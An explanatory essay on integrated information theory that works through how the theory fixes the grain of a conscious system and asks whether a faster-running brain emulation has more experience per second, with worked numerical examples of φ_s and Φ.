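# Grain, speed and the amount of experience per second in integrated information theory

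## What does it mean to ask how much experience a mind has per second?

Integrated information theory (IIT) is a theory of consciousness that the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi first proposed in 2004. Its proponents identify a conscious experience with a structure of causes and effects inside a physical system. They hold that this structure exists at one definite grain, meaning that its units have a specific size and change state over steps of a specific length. They also define a number meant to measure how much consciousness a system has at a given moment. This number is not defined per unit of time, so it is hard to compare minds that run at different speeds.

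An emulation is a computer program that reproduces the processing of a particular brain in detail. Suppose an emulation runs a thousand times faster than the brain it copies, and both are in pain for one second of clock time. In that second, the emulation does as much processing as the brain does in 1,000 seconds. Does the emulation suffer more than the brain does?

Someone who can stop only one of the two pains needs to know how much experience the emulation has in that second. If it has a quarter of an hour of agony, stopping its pain is far more urgent. If it has one second's worth, neither pain has priority. The answer also matters to whoever sets the program's speed, because slowing the emulation to the brain's pace for that second would spare it almost all of the pain on the first view and none on the second.

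The case assumes that the emulation is conscious. Tononi and Boly (2025), in *Integrated Information Theory*, deny that a present-day computer would be conscious, even if it did everything a person does. The assumption can stand for now, because the question about speed arises for any fast mind, whatever its hardware.

Clock speed is the number of update cycles a digital circuit completes per second, and it differs from the speed of an emulation. For example, a program that needs a million cycles to compute one millisecond of brain activity runs at the same speed as the brain on a one-gigahertz chip. To run a thousand times faster, it needs either a chip a thousand times faster or a way to do the same work in a thousand cycles. Objective duration is the time a clock travelling with the subject would measure, here one second for both. Subjective duration is the amount of time the subject lives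 through from its own point of view, however one analyses that. Valence is how good or bad an experience feels.

### From experience to a physical system

IIT's proponents start with experience itself, whereas most research on consciousness starts with the brain and asks which of its processes give rise to experience. In *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, the current reference version, Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2023) begin with properties that they take to be true of every conceivable experience. Their example is waking up to a white wall, a bed and one's own body. The scene exists for the person who wakes, it is this scene and no other, and its left and right sides belong to a single experience. It has limits, since it leaves out the wall behind the person's head. It also has parts that are related to each other, such as the body lying on the bed. For each property, they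 then state a requirement that a physical system must meet to be conscious. They use "physical" to mean only that one can manipulate the system and observe what follows.

| Property of every experience | Requirement on the physical system |
|---|---|
| Existence: there is something | Its units can undergo effects and produce them |
| Intrinsicality: it exists for itself | It has causes and effects within itself |
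| Information: it is this one | Its present state selects one particular cause and one particular effect |
| Integration: it is a whole | It does so as a whole, beyond what its parts do separately |
| Exclusion: it is this whole, no less and no more | It has one definite set of units, at one definite grain |
| Composition: it has structure | Subsets of its units have causes and effects that overlap |

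The theory's claims about grain all depend on exclusion. In *Integrated information theory*, a sympathetic but critical review, Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026) remark that exclusion is arguably the only one of these properties that is not obvious from introspection, though they still think it is a reasonable assumption.

The calculation starts from a table called the transition probability matrix. For each possible state of a system, the table gives the probability of each possible next state. A system of two on/off units has four states, so its table has sixteen entries. To fill them in, an experimenter would have to put the system into every state and record the outcome, because watching it run would miss any state it never visits. A step from one state to the next is called an update, and the table doesn't include how long an update lasts.

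A toy case shows what the theorist does with the table. Let two units, A and B, copy each other at every update, and let A be on and B off. The next state is then certain: A off, B on. Averaged over all four starting states, the probability of that outcome is only 1/4. Albantakis and colleagues measure how strongly a state fixes its effect by

*p* × log₂(*p* / *q*),

where *p* is the probability of the effect given the present state and *q* is its average probability over all starting states. For the copying pair this comes to 1 × log₂(4) = 2. If each unit copies correctly only nine times in ten, *p* drops to 0.81 and the result to about 1.37, so noise weakens the hold of the present on the future. A matching formula measures how strongly the present state points back to its cause.

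System integrated information, written φ_s, is the part of this power that belongs to the system as a whole. To find it, the theorist measures how much difference it makes to divide the system. For example, cutting the connection from A to B makes B's next state random, so the probability of the expected outcome falls from 1 to 1/2. The theorist considers the possible divisions, finds the one that makes the least difference, and takes the smaller of the cause and effect values across it. If some division makes no difference, φ_s is zero and the parts do not form a single system.

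Many overlapping sets of units can have some φ_s, and exclusion selects the one with the most. Albantakis and colleagues give the example of a network of three units, A, B and C, in one state. The three together have a φ_s of 0.13, and A alone has 0.04. A and B as a pair have 0.17, more than any set that overlaps with them, so under IIT the pair is conscious and the trio is not. IIT's proponents call such a set a complex. Exclusion also selects the grain, meaning the size of the units and the length of the time steps, that gives the highest φ_s. The formula for φ_s is still changing. Under the revision in *Intrinsic cause-effect power* (2025), whether a coarse or a fine description of a small test system has the higher φ_s depends on how noisy the system's units are.

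The theorist calculates the amount of consciousness only after identifying the complex. This involves going through every subset of the complex's units and working out the cause and effect of each (a "distinction") and the overlaps among these causes and effects ("relations"). Each distinction and relation has its own value of integrated information. The sum of those values is structure integrated information (Φ), which Albantakis and colleagues take to be the quantity of consciousness.

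φ_s determines which system is conscious and at which grain, while Φ measures how much consciousness that system has at one moment. Barrett and colleagues at one point describe the right grain as the one that maximises both, but IIT's proponents define it using only φ_s. This matters for fast minds because a finer grain is not selected merely because it would yield a larger Φ or more moments per second.

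Barrett and colleagues point out that no one has yet calculated either number for a real physical system, and they think the numbers are not even well defined for brains. The formulas require the next state to depend only on the present one, but at the grains modellers normally use, brain activity also depends on earlier states. Claims about the Φ of a brain or an emulation are therefore derived from definitions, not measurements.

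### A disputed theory

IIT has prominent defenders and many hostile critics. The critics posted an open letter in September 2023, The New York Times (2025) reported, and the dispute reached *Nature Neuroscience* in March 2025. IIT-Concerned, Klincewicz and Cheng (2025), with many co-signatories, argued there in *What Makes a Theory of Consciousness Unscientific?* that the theory is unscientific because its core claims are untestable even in principle. Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues replied in *Consciousness or pseudo-consciousness?* that the attack exposed a crisis in the dominant view, on which consciousness is a matter of computation and function. Gomez-Marin and Seth (2025) wrote in *A science of consciousness beyond pseudo-science and pseudo-consciousness* that more than 100 academics had backed the charge of pseudoscience, and they looked for lessons for the field. The following month,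 Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) published *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, which reported an experiment that proponents of both theories had helped to design. On the workspace theory, consciousness arises when the brain broadcasts information widely, with the prefrontal cortex in a leading role. The experimenters recorded the brain activity of 256 participants as they looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for between half a second and a second and a half. Some regions towards the back of the brain stayed active for as long as the picture was shown, as IIT's proponents had predicted, but the sustained synchronisation they had also predicted within those regions did not appear. The workspace theorists had predicted a burst of prefrontal activity when the picture vanished, and that was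 mostly missing too. The experiment does not bear directly on Φ or on grain, because it tested where in the brain each camp locates consciousness, and Ferrante and colleagues say that the mathematical core of either theory is difficult to test directly.

### Four things that "more" could mean

*Glossary of IIT Terms* (Grasso, Juel and colleagues, 2024) uses "experience" only for a single moment, "right here, right now", and never for a longer process or event. Tononi and Boly go further and hold that what exists is a structure in the present rather than a process that unfolds ("being is not happening"). On this usage, "experience per second" is not a quantity in the theory. A person who says that the emulation has more of it could mean any of four things.

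They could mean that the emulation has more Φ at each moment. In principle the differences could be huge. Tononi and Boly show that a complex of *n* on/off units has at most 2^*n* − 1 distinctions and 2^(2^*n* − 1) − 1 relations. Five units allow at most 31 distinctions and about 2.1 billion relations, and a sixth unit raises the limit on relations to about 9 × 10¹⁸. These are only limits on the number of distinctions and relations, and Φ itself could grow far more slowly. But a thousandfold difference in speed is small compared with them, so a comparison of minds by total Φ might depend mainly on how their substrates are built and hardly at all on how fast they run.

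More Φ does not necessarily mean more of anything people care about. Barrett and colleagues discuss a flat grid of logic gates, all switched off, whose Φ grows without limit as the grid gets larger. Under IIT, the grid would experience only empty space, without even the passing of time, and no further experience would follow while the gates stayed off. Barrett and colleagues conclude that Φ alone should not be read as "lots of consciousness". The example also shows that, under IIT, a system could have an enormous moment of experience without having many moments.

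"More experience" could also mean more pleasure or more pain. Φ is a sum over a whole structure, and it doesn't measure how pleasant or horrible the experience is. Albantakis and colleagues list mood among the features that an experience can lack, and the glossary classes pain, along with colour, as one of the accidental qualities that IIT's proponents hope to explain by the shape of the structure. The definition of Φ therefore allows a moment of agony and a moment of mild boredom to have the same value. Barrett and colleagues doubt that IIT could capture the capacity for suffering even if it used several measures instead of one. If we stipulate that the emulation's pain is as intense as the brain's at each moment, any extra suffering in its second must come from time rather than intensity.

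Time can be measured by how long it feels. An hour in a waiting room can seem longer than an hour at the cinema, but nobody concludes that the brain ran faster in the waiting room. The emulation is a more extreme case. If its judgements match those the brain would make after the same processing, a clock that ticks once a second would seem to it to tick about every seventeen minutes. IIT does not settle the ethical dispute over whether the emulation has therefore lived through more time in the sense that matters for its welfare. IIT's proponents do, however, treat the feeling of time flowing as an optional feature of experience, absent from some altered states, and attribute it to networks whose units form a directed chain. On that account, a single moment can contain a sense of flow, so how long a stretch of time feels could change without changing how many moments it contains, and vice versa.

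The number of moments still depends on the length of the step at which φ_s is greatest. Suppose, for illustration, that each moment of the brain's experience lasts a tenth of a second, so that the second of pain contains ten. If the emulation's moments shrink in proportion to its processing time, it has ten thousand in the same second. If they stay a tenth of a second long, it has ten, like the brain, and each covers a hundred seconds' worth of brain processing. Grasso and colleagues leave open step lengths from microseconds to whole seconds. IIT's proponents call the step's length the update grain and count it in micro updates, the smallest steps the system takes, so converting it to seconds requires knowing how long a micro update lasts.

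## How does the theory fix the grain of a conscious system?

The update grain has to be settled together with the size of the units and what counts as a change in their state, because φ_s depends on all three. Marshall, Findlay and colleagues (2026) set out the current procedure in *Intrinsic units*. In outline, they describe the same system at every possible grain, calculate φ_s for each description and keep the description with the highest value. They call the units in that description the system's intrinsic units and hold that only these account for its experience. A neuroscientist may still study ion channels, neurons or whole brain regions, whichever is useful, but on their view only one of these scales matters to the conscious subject.

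The procedure starts from micro units, the finest units that anyone can manipulate and observe. Each has exactly two states, "this way" and "not this way". Marshall and colleagues argue that a third state would need a mechanism inside the unit to distinguish it from the other two, so the unit would not be the finest.

### How to build a larger unit

A macro unit is coarser than a micro unit because it has several parts, because its state covers several updates, or both. To define one, the theorist specifies four things:

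- its constituents, which are the micro units it consists of;
- its update grain τ, which is the number of micro updates that its state covers;
- a mapping, which labels every possible history of the constituents over those τ updates as either "on" or "off";
- its share of the background, meaning the micro units outside the system that may pass its influence on to other units.

If a macro unit has two constituents, A and B, they have four possible joint states over a single update. Under one possible mapping, the macro unit is on only when both constituents are on. Over two updates, A and B have sixteen possible histories. A mapping could require both to be on at both steps, or it could depend only on B's state at the last step. For *n* constituents over τ updates, the number of possible mappings is 2^(2^(τ*n*)) − 2. The 2 is subtracted to exclude the two mappings that give every history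 the same label. Two constituents have 14 mappings over one update and 65,534 over two, while four constituents over two updates have about 10⁷⁷.

The τ updates end with the present one, so a macro unit's state can change at every micro update, which matters for counting moments.

Macro units, like micro units, have only two states, and for much the same reason. Marshall and colleagues argue that if a macro unit had more, the theorist would credit the coarse description with causal power that belongs to the fine one. As a result, neurons can fire at a different rate, or with different timing, without switching the state of the macro unit they belong to. Oddly, such a change may have clear effects on the rest of the brain, but Marshall and colleagues say it has no effect on experience.

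The background's current state can affect a system's causal power at any grain, but dividing the background among macro units matters only when a state covers more than one update. Suppose A influences C only through X, a unit outside the system. X cannot pass A's influence on to C within one update, but it can within two. Marshall and colleagues allow this, but they assign X to a single macro unit to avoid counting its causal power twice. For the same reason, two macro units cannot share a constituent, and one macro unit's constituents cannot relay another's influence.

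Macro units can also be nested. If a unit's state covers two updates of intermediate units, and each of those updates covers four micro updates, the unit's τ is eight.

### Which groups can serve as units

With so many mappings available, a theorist could invent a macro unit out of unrelated parts. Marshall and colleagues rule this out with an example they call "Out of nothing, nothing comes".

Four micro units sit at the corners of a square, all off. When all four are off, each has a 0.05 probability of being on at the next update. That probability rises by 0.05 if the unit itself is on and by 0.6 if its horizontal neighbour is on. Vertical neighbours aren't connected, so a vertical pair has a φ_s of 0, whereas each unit on its own has a φ_s of 0.024. Treating the vertical pair as one unit would therefore combine two unrelated things.

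Marshall and colleagues then add a very weak vertical connection, which raises a unit's probability of turning on by 0.01 if its vertical neighbour is on. The vertical pair's φ_s rises to 0.005, so the pair is now a whole in a minimal sense. But each member still has more φ_s alone than the two have together, so the pair still cannot serve as a unit. When they strengthen the connection to 0.25, the pair has more φ_s than either member and can serve as a unit.

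Under the rule behind these verdicts, a unit's constituents must together have a φ_s above zero. Their φ_s must also be higher than that of any other valid system built from them and their share of the background, at the same update grain or a finer one. Marshall and colleagues call such a group "maximally irreducible within". The group need not have more φ_s than the larger sets that contain it. If it had to, no complex could have several units, because a complex must have more φ_s than every system that overlaps with it, including the constituents of each of its units.

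### The search across grains

The search works upwards from the micro units:

1. Calculate φ_s for every set of micro units.
2. Take the sets that are maximally irreducible within, and turn each into possible macro units by trying out update grains, mappings and shares of the background.
3. Build systems from all the units now available, micro and macro, and calculate φ_s for each system.
4. Use the systems that qualify as constituents of still larger units, and repeat until no new units appear.
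5. Among systems that have any micro units in common, keep the one with the highest φ_s. That system is the complex.

Calculating φ_s for a system of macro units requires a transition probability matrix for their states. The micro matrix isn't enough, because it includes routes of influence that don't belong to the macro description. The theorist therefore replaces some connections with random input, so that one macro unit's constituents cannot relay another's influence, and uses the altered matrix to work out the probability of each sequence of micro states. In this calculation, the background starts in its actual state and then changes from update to update. Finally, the mappings convert the sequences into macro states.

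This calculation requires a way to set a macro unit to a given state. To set a unit to "off", the theorist averages the results over every history of its constituents that the mapping labels "off", giving each history equal weight. Once the macro table is complete, the rest of the calculation is the same as for micro units and doesn't use the micro states.

The units of one system can have different grains. A single micro unit that updates at every step could belong to the same complex as a macro unit with twenty constituents and a τ of eight. Marshall and colleagues look for the highest φ_s of the whole system, and requiring every unit to have the same grain could lower that maximum but never raise it. Grouping micro units might raise φ_s where the system is noisy and lower it where the system is reliable. They therefore use a system's "grain" to mean the whole arrangement of units, each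 with its own size and τ.

This makes it harder to say how long one step of a conscious system lasts. If one unit has a τ of one and another has a τ of eight, the system has no single τ to convert into seconds. Marshall and colleagues write in their discussion that only one time scale matters to the conscious subject, but their definitions don't guarantee that a complex has only one.

### Three systems with more φ_s at a coarse grain

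The theory has to compare grains because the finest description of a system does not always have the highest φ_s. Marshall and colleagues give three small systems for which a coarser description has a higher value.

The smallest system has two micro units, A and B, both off. The probability that a unit will be on after the next update is 0.95 if both units are on, 0.06 if only its neighbour is on, and 0.05 otherwise. Each unit alone has a φ_s of 0 and the pair has 0.005, so the pair qualifies as a macro unit. Marshall and colleagues tried all 14 mappings over one update. The mapping with the highest φ_s, 0.788, counts the macro unit as on only when A and B are both on.

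The published probabilities explain the size of the jump. When A and B are both off, cutting the connection between them hardly matters, because a neighbour's state shifts a unit's chances only between 0.05 and 0.06. The macro unit usually keeps its state, staying off with a probability of about 0.997 and staying on with a probability of about 0.90. It is also a single unit with nothing to cut, so all of its influence on its own next state counts towards φ_s.

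The result is fragile, though. If the 0.06 were 0.05, like the other low probabilities, cutting a connection would make no difference to the next state when both units are off. By the published definitions, the pair's φ_s would then be zero and it could no longer serve as a macro unit. A change of one percentage point in the probability of one kind of transition would therefore lower the highest φ_s in the system from 0.788 to 0. The rule for units also compares a pair's φ_s with that of its members and sets no minimum. The weakly connected pair in the square had the same φ_s as this pair, 0.005, but it failed because its members had 0.024 each.

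The next system has four micro units, all off, with A and B in one row and C and D in the other. A unit's probability of turning on is 0.05, plus 0.01 if it is already on, plus 0.1 if its neighbour in the row is on, plus 0.8 if both units in the other row are on. So each row mostly follows the other. Each row has a φ_s of 0.044, compared with 0.004 for A or B alone and 0.020 for all four units together. Marshall and colleagues turn each row into a macro unit that is on when both its members are on. The two macro units more or less copy each other, and together they have a φ_s of 1.004. This kind of grouping, in which only the number of micro units that are on matters, is called coarse-graining.

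The last system needs a longer update grain. It has eight units, all on, divided into two halves. In the left half, A and B approximately copy G in the right half, and C turns on if A or B is on. The right half mirrors this, with G in the role of C. A signal from G therefore takes one update to reach A and B and another to reach C. Marshall and colleagues turn each half into a macro unit with a τ of two. The left macro unit's state depends only on C, and the right one's depends only on G. This is called black-boxing, because the mapping ignores everything inside the macro unit except its output. It suits macro units whose parts have different functions, because averaging would obscure those differences.

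| System | Highest φ_s with micro units only | φ_s with macro units | Update grain of the macro units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two units | 0.005 | 0.788 | 1 |
| Four units in two rows | 0.044 | 1.004 | 1 |
| Eight units in two halves | 0.135 | 1.118 | 2 |

For the two larger systems, Marshall and colleagues tested a promising mapping but not the others. Their figures show that some macro description has more φ_s than every micro description, but not which description has the most. The grain therefore remains unknown, even for a system of eight units.

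### Two units that copy each other

Changing the update grain can also change the number of systems. Suppose again that A and B copy each other, each correctly with a probability of 0.9, and that A is on and B is off.

Over one update, each unit's next state depends only on the other unit. The most likely next state, A off and B on, again has a probability of 0.81. Cutting the connection from A to B lowers this to 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The loss is 0.81 × log₂(0.81 / 0.45), or about 0.69, and cutting the connection from B to A gives the same loss. Neither unit has any φ_s alone, because neither affects its own next state. A and B therefore form one system.

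Now suppose someone reads the units only at every second update. Between readings, A's state has been copied to B and back. It is unchanged if both copies were correct or both were wrong, which has a probability of 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. The same is true of B. At this grain each unit depends only on itself, so cutting the connections between A and B makes no difference. The pair has a φ_s of zero and splits into two separate units, each with a φ_s of 0.82 × log₂(0.82 / 0.5), or about 0.59. At every third update, each unit depends on the other again and matches the other's previous reading with a probability of 0.756.

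The same units form one candidate for consciousness on one reading and two on another. The exclusion postulate selects the reading with the highest φ_s, which here is the pair over one update.

The 2026 rules treat the intermediate step less simply. To work out A's state over two updates, Marshall and colleagues would replace the inputs to B with random ones, because B is a separate unit and must not relay A's influence back to A. B's state at the intermediate update would then be random, and the probability for A's state at the second update would be 0.5 instead of 0.82. A also could not become a two-update unit, because it has no effect on itself over one update, so its φ_s is zero and it fails the test for constituents. Someone who recorded the units only at every second update would see two units that each seem to depend on themselves, but the two-system reading is not a candidate under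 these rules.

### Can a coarse description really have more causal power?

The idea that a coarse description can have more causal power than a fine one began with a simpler measure called effective information, used in *Quantifying causal emergence shows that macro can beat micro* (Hoel, Albantakis and Tononi, 2013). Effective information is how much a system's present state narrows down its next one, in bits, averaged over all its present states with equal weight. Noise lowers it, and so does degeneracy, which means that several states lead to the same next state.

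Grouping reduces the number of states, which lowers the maximum possible effective information. But it can also average out noise, and this can raise effective information overall. *Brain Organization and Information Integration* (Hoel, 2016), a dissertation that includes the 2013 paper, gives an example with four noisy logic gates. The gates have sixteen states, so their effective information could be as high as 4 bits, but it is only 1.15 bits. Grouping them into two macro units lowers the maximum to 2 bits but raises the effective information to 1.55 bits.

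The same can happen with time. Hoel describes two units that respond to bursts of two spikes with bursts of their own. Over one time step, they have 0.16 bits of effective information, because one step is too short to contain a burst. Over two steps, they have 1.38 bits. Treating the two steps as one macro step, in which each unit is either bursting or not, raises this to 2 bits, the maximum for two on/off units. In a network of nine neuron-like units, grouping both units and steps raises effective information from 0.59 to 3.51 bits.

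In *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson objects to how this comparison assigns probabilities. He thinks the probability of each macro state should be the sum of the probabilities of the micro states it contains. Hoel and his co-authors instead make the macro states equally likely, whatever this implies for the micro states.

In the two-unit system above, this choice determines which description has more effective information. If the four micro states are equally likely, the published probabilities give the pair 0.71 bits. The macro unit has 0.75 bits if "on" and "off" are equally likely. But "off" covers three of the four micro states, so Aaronson's rule gives it a weight of three quarters, and the macro unit then has only 0.64 bits. Under his rule, the coarse description can never have more effective information than the fine one,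 because grouping states cannot add information (the data processing inequality).

Hoel defends equal weights by arguing that each level needs its own test. Finding out what a macro unit does requires trying out its states, which are on and off. He compares this to measuring the capacity of a communication channel, where engineers look for the inputs that transmit the most information. This is a reasonable way to measure what a system could do at a given level, but it is less clear that it identifies the level at which the causes really are, which IIT needs to do.

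The objection matters less for φ_s. Marshall and colleagues also give macro states equal weight, but if "off" had a weight of three quarters in their smallest example, the macro unit's φ_s would fall only from 0.788 to about 0.36, still far above the pair's 0.005. Most of the macro unit's advantage in this example comes from the fact that no division can split it, which has little to do with the weights. A better objection to the example is that grouping two weakly connected units shouldn't make their weak connection stop counting. Marshall and colleagues would answer that the macro unit has no internal structure from the system's own perspective, but this assumes that the macro unit is the right unit, which is the point in dispute.

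There is also evidence that the gains are not peculiar to one measure. Comolatti and Hoel (2025), in *Consilience in Causation*, tested more than a dozen measures of causation from different fields and found that each can be higher for a coarse description than for a fine one. Effective information was the most conservative of these.

### How the rule for grain changed

Effective information cannot pick out a conscious system because it doesn't test whether the system is a single whole. For two unconnected networks, it is just the sum of their separate values. Hoel, Albantakis and colleagues (2016) therefore used Φ instead in *Can the macro beat the micro?*, where Φ had the role that φ_s has now. According to Hoel's dissertation, they found that Φ could peak at a coarser grain in units, in time or in both, particularly in noisy or highly degenerate systems. In *Emergence of Integrated Information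 at Macro Timescales in Real Neural Recordings*, Leung and Tsuchiya (2022) later examined whether Φ peaks at a coarser grain in time, using neural recordings from fruit flies instead of logic gates.

Those early macro units were averages, which poorly describe something like a neuron, whose parts do different jobs. Marshall, Albantakis and Tononi (2016) introduced black boxes to deal with this in *Black-boxing and cause-effect power*. The 2018 journal version includes a system of three logic gates. Each gate turns on when exactly one of its two inputs is on, and each signal passes through a relay unit that delays it by one update. The fine description has nine units (three gates and six relays) and a Φ of 0.25. With the relays hidden inside black boxes and a τ of two, there are three units and Φ is 1.875.

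Black-boxing can raise integration even when there is no noise to average out, as in this system, where the gates and relays are perfectly reliable. In the fine description, each gate constrains only the relays next to it, so a cut through the system damages one mechanism and leaves the others intact. In the coarse description, pairs of gates jointly constrain the whole system, so any cut damages all of these joint mechanisms.

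The 2018 rules differ from the present ones in ways that affect the choice of grain. All macro units in a system had to have the same update grain. To test whether a system was a whole, the theorist cut connections between micro units, and these cuts often split a macro unit. Marshall and colleagues now think splitting macro units contradicted the claim that the system exists, from its own perspective, as a set of macro units. In the 2026 procedure, the theorist cuts only between macro units, and the test for constituents prevents the theorist from grouping unrelated parts.

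The 2018 paper also accepted local maxima. A grain counted as definite if no neighbouring grain, one step finer or coarser, had a higher Φ, so one physical system could have several definite grains. The current rule accepts only the description with the highest φ_s among all that overlap. For the brain, Marshall and colleagues suggest that synapses, neurons and groups of neurons might all be local maxima, but they would count only one grain as the grain of consciousness. Counting the moments of experience in a second requires this stricter rule, because several valid grains would give several counts.

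### What happens when the units are too reliable

Marshall and colleagues calculated their three examples with the 2023 version of φ_s. *Intrinsic cause-effect power*, whose journal version appeared in April 2026, eleven days before theirs, changes the measure. It adds the requirement that a system's present state must leave more than one next state possible. The argument is that if one next state is certain, the system has only one option from its own perspective and so cannot make a difference to itself.

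The new term, intrinsic differentiation, is −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability of the effect that the present state specifies. A matching term covers the cause. φ_s cannot exceed the smaller of the two. If the effect is certain, differentiation is zero and so is φ_s. The φ_s of the perfectly reliable copying pair from the previous section therefore falls to zero, while that of the pair that copies with probability 0.9 falls to about 0.30.

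The paper applies the new measure to the smallest of the three systems but with an adjustable noise level. Each unit turns on with probability *p* when both are off and with probability 1 − *p* when both are on. The macro unit has more φ_s than the pair only when *p* is between 0.096 and 0.5. Marshall and colleagues used 0.05, below this range, so under the new measure the pair has more φ_s and their example no longer shows what they designed it to show.

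The macro unit falls short of the pair because it is too reliable. When it is off, it stays off with a probability of about 0.997, so its differentiation is −log₂(0.997), or about 0.004, just under the pair's 0.005. The same calculation changes the result for the four units in two rows. The two macro units both stay off with a probability of about 0.986, which limits their φ_s to about 0.020, whereas a single row of micro units has 0.044. Under the published mapping, the macro units therefore no longer have a higher φ_s than the micro units, though another mapping might do better.

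This weakens the original argument for coarse grains. Hoel and his co-authors showed that grouping helps by averaging out noise, but under the new measure a system can have too little noise. *Intrinsic cause-effect power* nevertheless maintains that macro units often have more alternatives than their constituents, because many micro states can underlie the same macro state and lead to different outcomes, and because the background keeps fluctuating. That may well be true of brains, but in these two examples grouping made the units more predictable.

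The new measure could also lengthen the update grain. Marshall and colleagues argue that a single micro unit can never have its highest φ_s over several updates, because noise accumulates with each one. This is correct for the older φ_s. A unit that keeps its state with a probability of 0.99 at each update has an older φ_s of about 0.98 over one update, and less over any longer period. Its new φ_s over one update is only about 0.014, because its state has almost no chance of changing. After 35 updates, the probability that its state is the same is about 0.75. If its macro state is defined as its state at the last of those updates, its new φ_s over those 35 updates is about 0.42, close to the maximum of 0.427 for a single unit.

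This result follows from the published formulas, although it appears in neither paper. If it holds for larger systems, the update grain depends on both how reliable each micro update is and how the units are connected. Very reliable hardware could then have a grain spanning many more updates than that of noisy hardware with the same wiring.

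## Does running the same system faster change its integrated information?

If every process in a system speeds up by the same factor, its φ_s and Φ stay the same and only the length of its grain in seconds changes. This follows from the published definitions but is not a claim made by IIT's proponents. It is also idealised, because running a machine faster doesn't speed up its underlying physics, and because critics doubt that φ_s has a value for real systems at all.

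φ_s is calculated by comparing probabilities before and after a division of the system. In *System Integrated Information*, Marshall, Grasso and colleagues (2022) find the weakest division by comparing each result with the highest value any system could have for that division, which they prove is the number of connections cut. The calculation therefore uses probabilities and counts, but not the length of an update in seconds.

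The system's speed also plays no part in the search for the grain, because τ is a number of micro updates and every macro table is derived from the micro table.

Suppose two systems have the same micro table, current state and recent history, but one completes each micro update in 1/*k* of the time. The history matters because a macro unit's state covers its last τ updates. Every candidate description of the slow system has a counterpart in the fast one with the same φ_s, so the same complex is selected in both, with the same τ and the same Φ. If two overlapping candidates tie for the highest φ_s in the slow system, they also tie in the fast one, and under the 2022 rules neither counts as a complex in either system.

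For example, suppose a micro update lasts one millisecond and the complex has a τ of 100, so its grain is 100 milliseconds. Running everything 1,000 times faster gives:

| | Original | 1,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| Micro update | 1 millisecond | 1 microsecond |
| Update grain τ | 100 | 100 |
| Grain in clock time | 100 milliseconds | 0.1 milliseconds |
| φ_s and Φ in matching states | unchanged | unchanged |
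| Micro updates per second | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Grains that fit end to end in a second | 10 | 10,000 |

The fast system passes through 1,000 times as many states per second. Whether it also has 1,000 times as many experiences depends on how one counts moments.

The fast system cannot keep a grain of 100 milliseconds. That grain would need a τ of 100,000, which in the slow system lasts 100 seconds and has a lower φ_s than a τ of 100. The φ_s values are the same in the fast system, so a τ of 100,000 is not selected there either.

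The pair of units that copy each other with a probability of 0.9 shows why very long steps yield little integrated information. After *n* updates, a unit's state matches the one it descends from with probability (1 + 0.8^*n*)/2. After 20 updates this is 0.506, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. Someone who read a fast pair only once per thousand updates could not distinguish its states from random noise.

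Since IIT's proponents identify an experience with a cause-effect structure, the two systems would also have the same kind of experience when in matching states. Under IIT, a uniform speed-up would not change how intense a pain is at any one moment.

### When only part of the system speeds up

The derivation requires the whole table to stay the same, so every process has to speed up by the same factor. Even a small mismatch can invalidate the derivation. For example, if A in the copying pair runs twice as fast while B keeps its old pace, B copies A only at every second update of A and holds its state in between.

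While B holds still, A copies B and loses its own earlier state before B can copy it. When B next copies A, it gets its own state back. A has no effect on B during an update in which B holds still, so the pair's effect value is zero if such an update comes next, and its cause value is zero if one has just happened. One or the other is always true, and φ_s is the smaller of the two values, so the pair's φ_s is always zero. (This treats whatever times B's updates as part of the background.) Neither unit has any φ_s alone, so they can't form macro units with a longer grain either, and doubling the speed of one unit has therefore destroyed the complex.

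The connections between units may also fail to speed up with the units themselves. Suppose a signal takes 10 milliseconds to travel between two brain regions and a micro update lasts one millisecond, so the signal arrives after 10 updates. If an engineer makes the units 1,000 times faster but the signal still takes 10 milliseconds, it arrives after 10,000 updates. The theorist then has to include a much longer chain of relays in the table, so the fast system is no longer the same system.

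Faster hardware may also make more errors. Marshall, Grasso and colleagues give an example with four perfectly reliable units whose present state specifies its effect with a strength of 4, measured before any division of the system. When they make one unit noisy, so that it reaches its expected state with a probability of only 0.6, the strength drops to 1.95. Under the revised φ_s, which penalises systems that are too predictable, some extra noise could raise the value. Errors caused by speed can therefore lower or raise φ_s.

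Over longer periods, the table changes, such as when a brain learns. In *Intrinsic units*, Marshall and colleagues call a fixed table a convenient assumption and expect the real one to change at every update. For the two systems to keep matching, those changes have to speed up as well. A synapse that strengthens over an hour in the original would have to strengthen in 3.6 seconds in the faster system.

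Integrated information may also depend on whether the background, meaning everything outside the system, speeds up too. At the finest grain, the effect side of φ_s depends only on the background's present state, so the background's speed doesn't matter. The cause side can differ, because the theorist has to infer the background's previous state from its present one, which is easier if the background rarely changes. At longer grains, the background can relay influence between the system's units, and if it doesn't speed up with them, the signal may arrive too late to count.

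Slow inputs also lead the system through different states. If a film runs at 30 frames per second, a slow viewer with a grain of 100 milliseconds sees three frames per grain, while a fast viewer with a grain of 0.1 milliseconds sees each frame for about 333 grains. The fast viewer's Φ may then differ from the slow viewer's most of the time, although the formula would give them the same Φ in the same state. For the fast viewer to go through the same states as the slow one, its film would have to run at 30,000 frames per second.

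### When the micro update cannot get shorter

The derivation also assumes that micro updates can take less time, but a fast emulation would not work that way. Marshall and colleagues hold that a micro unit's updates cannot be divided into finer ones, and they describe a whole universe with a single table, in which all the micro units update together. Micro updates therefore take the same time in a brain and in an emulation in the same universe. The emulation is faster because it does the same processing in fewer micro updates, which means its part of the table differs from the brain's.

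Relativistic time dilation is a real case in which everything slows down together. Measured by clocks on Earth, every process on a spaceship travelling at 87 per cent of the speed of light takes about twice as long, including those in a passenger's brain. But the ship's clocks slow down too, so the passenger's grain is the same length as usual when measured on board.

A fixed micro update limits how fast a complex can run, because no grain can be shorter than one micro update. A complex with a τ of 100 can become at most 100 times faster, so the thousandfold speed-up in the example would be impossible. If the micro update is vastly shorter than anything that happens in a neuron, this limit does not matter in practice.

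Within the limit, the fast system can still have the same φ_s as the slow one. If it has the same macro table when described at its smaller τ, its φ_s at that grain is the same. The theorist must then check that this description still has a higher φ_s than the alternatives, which are different for the fast system. Speeding up a system can change its parts. In the eight-unit system with a τ of two, an engineer would have to connect G directly to C to halve the time a signal takes between them, leaving A and B with nothing to relay.

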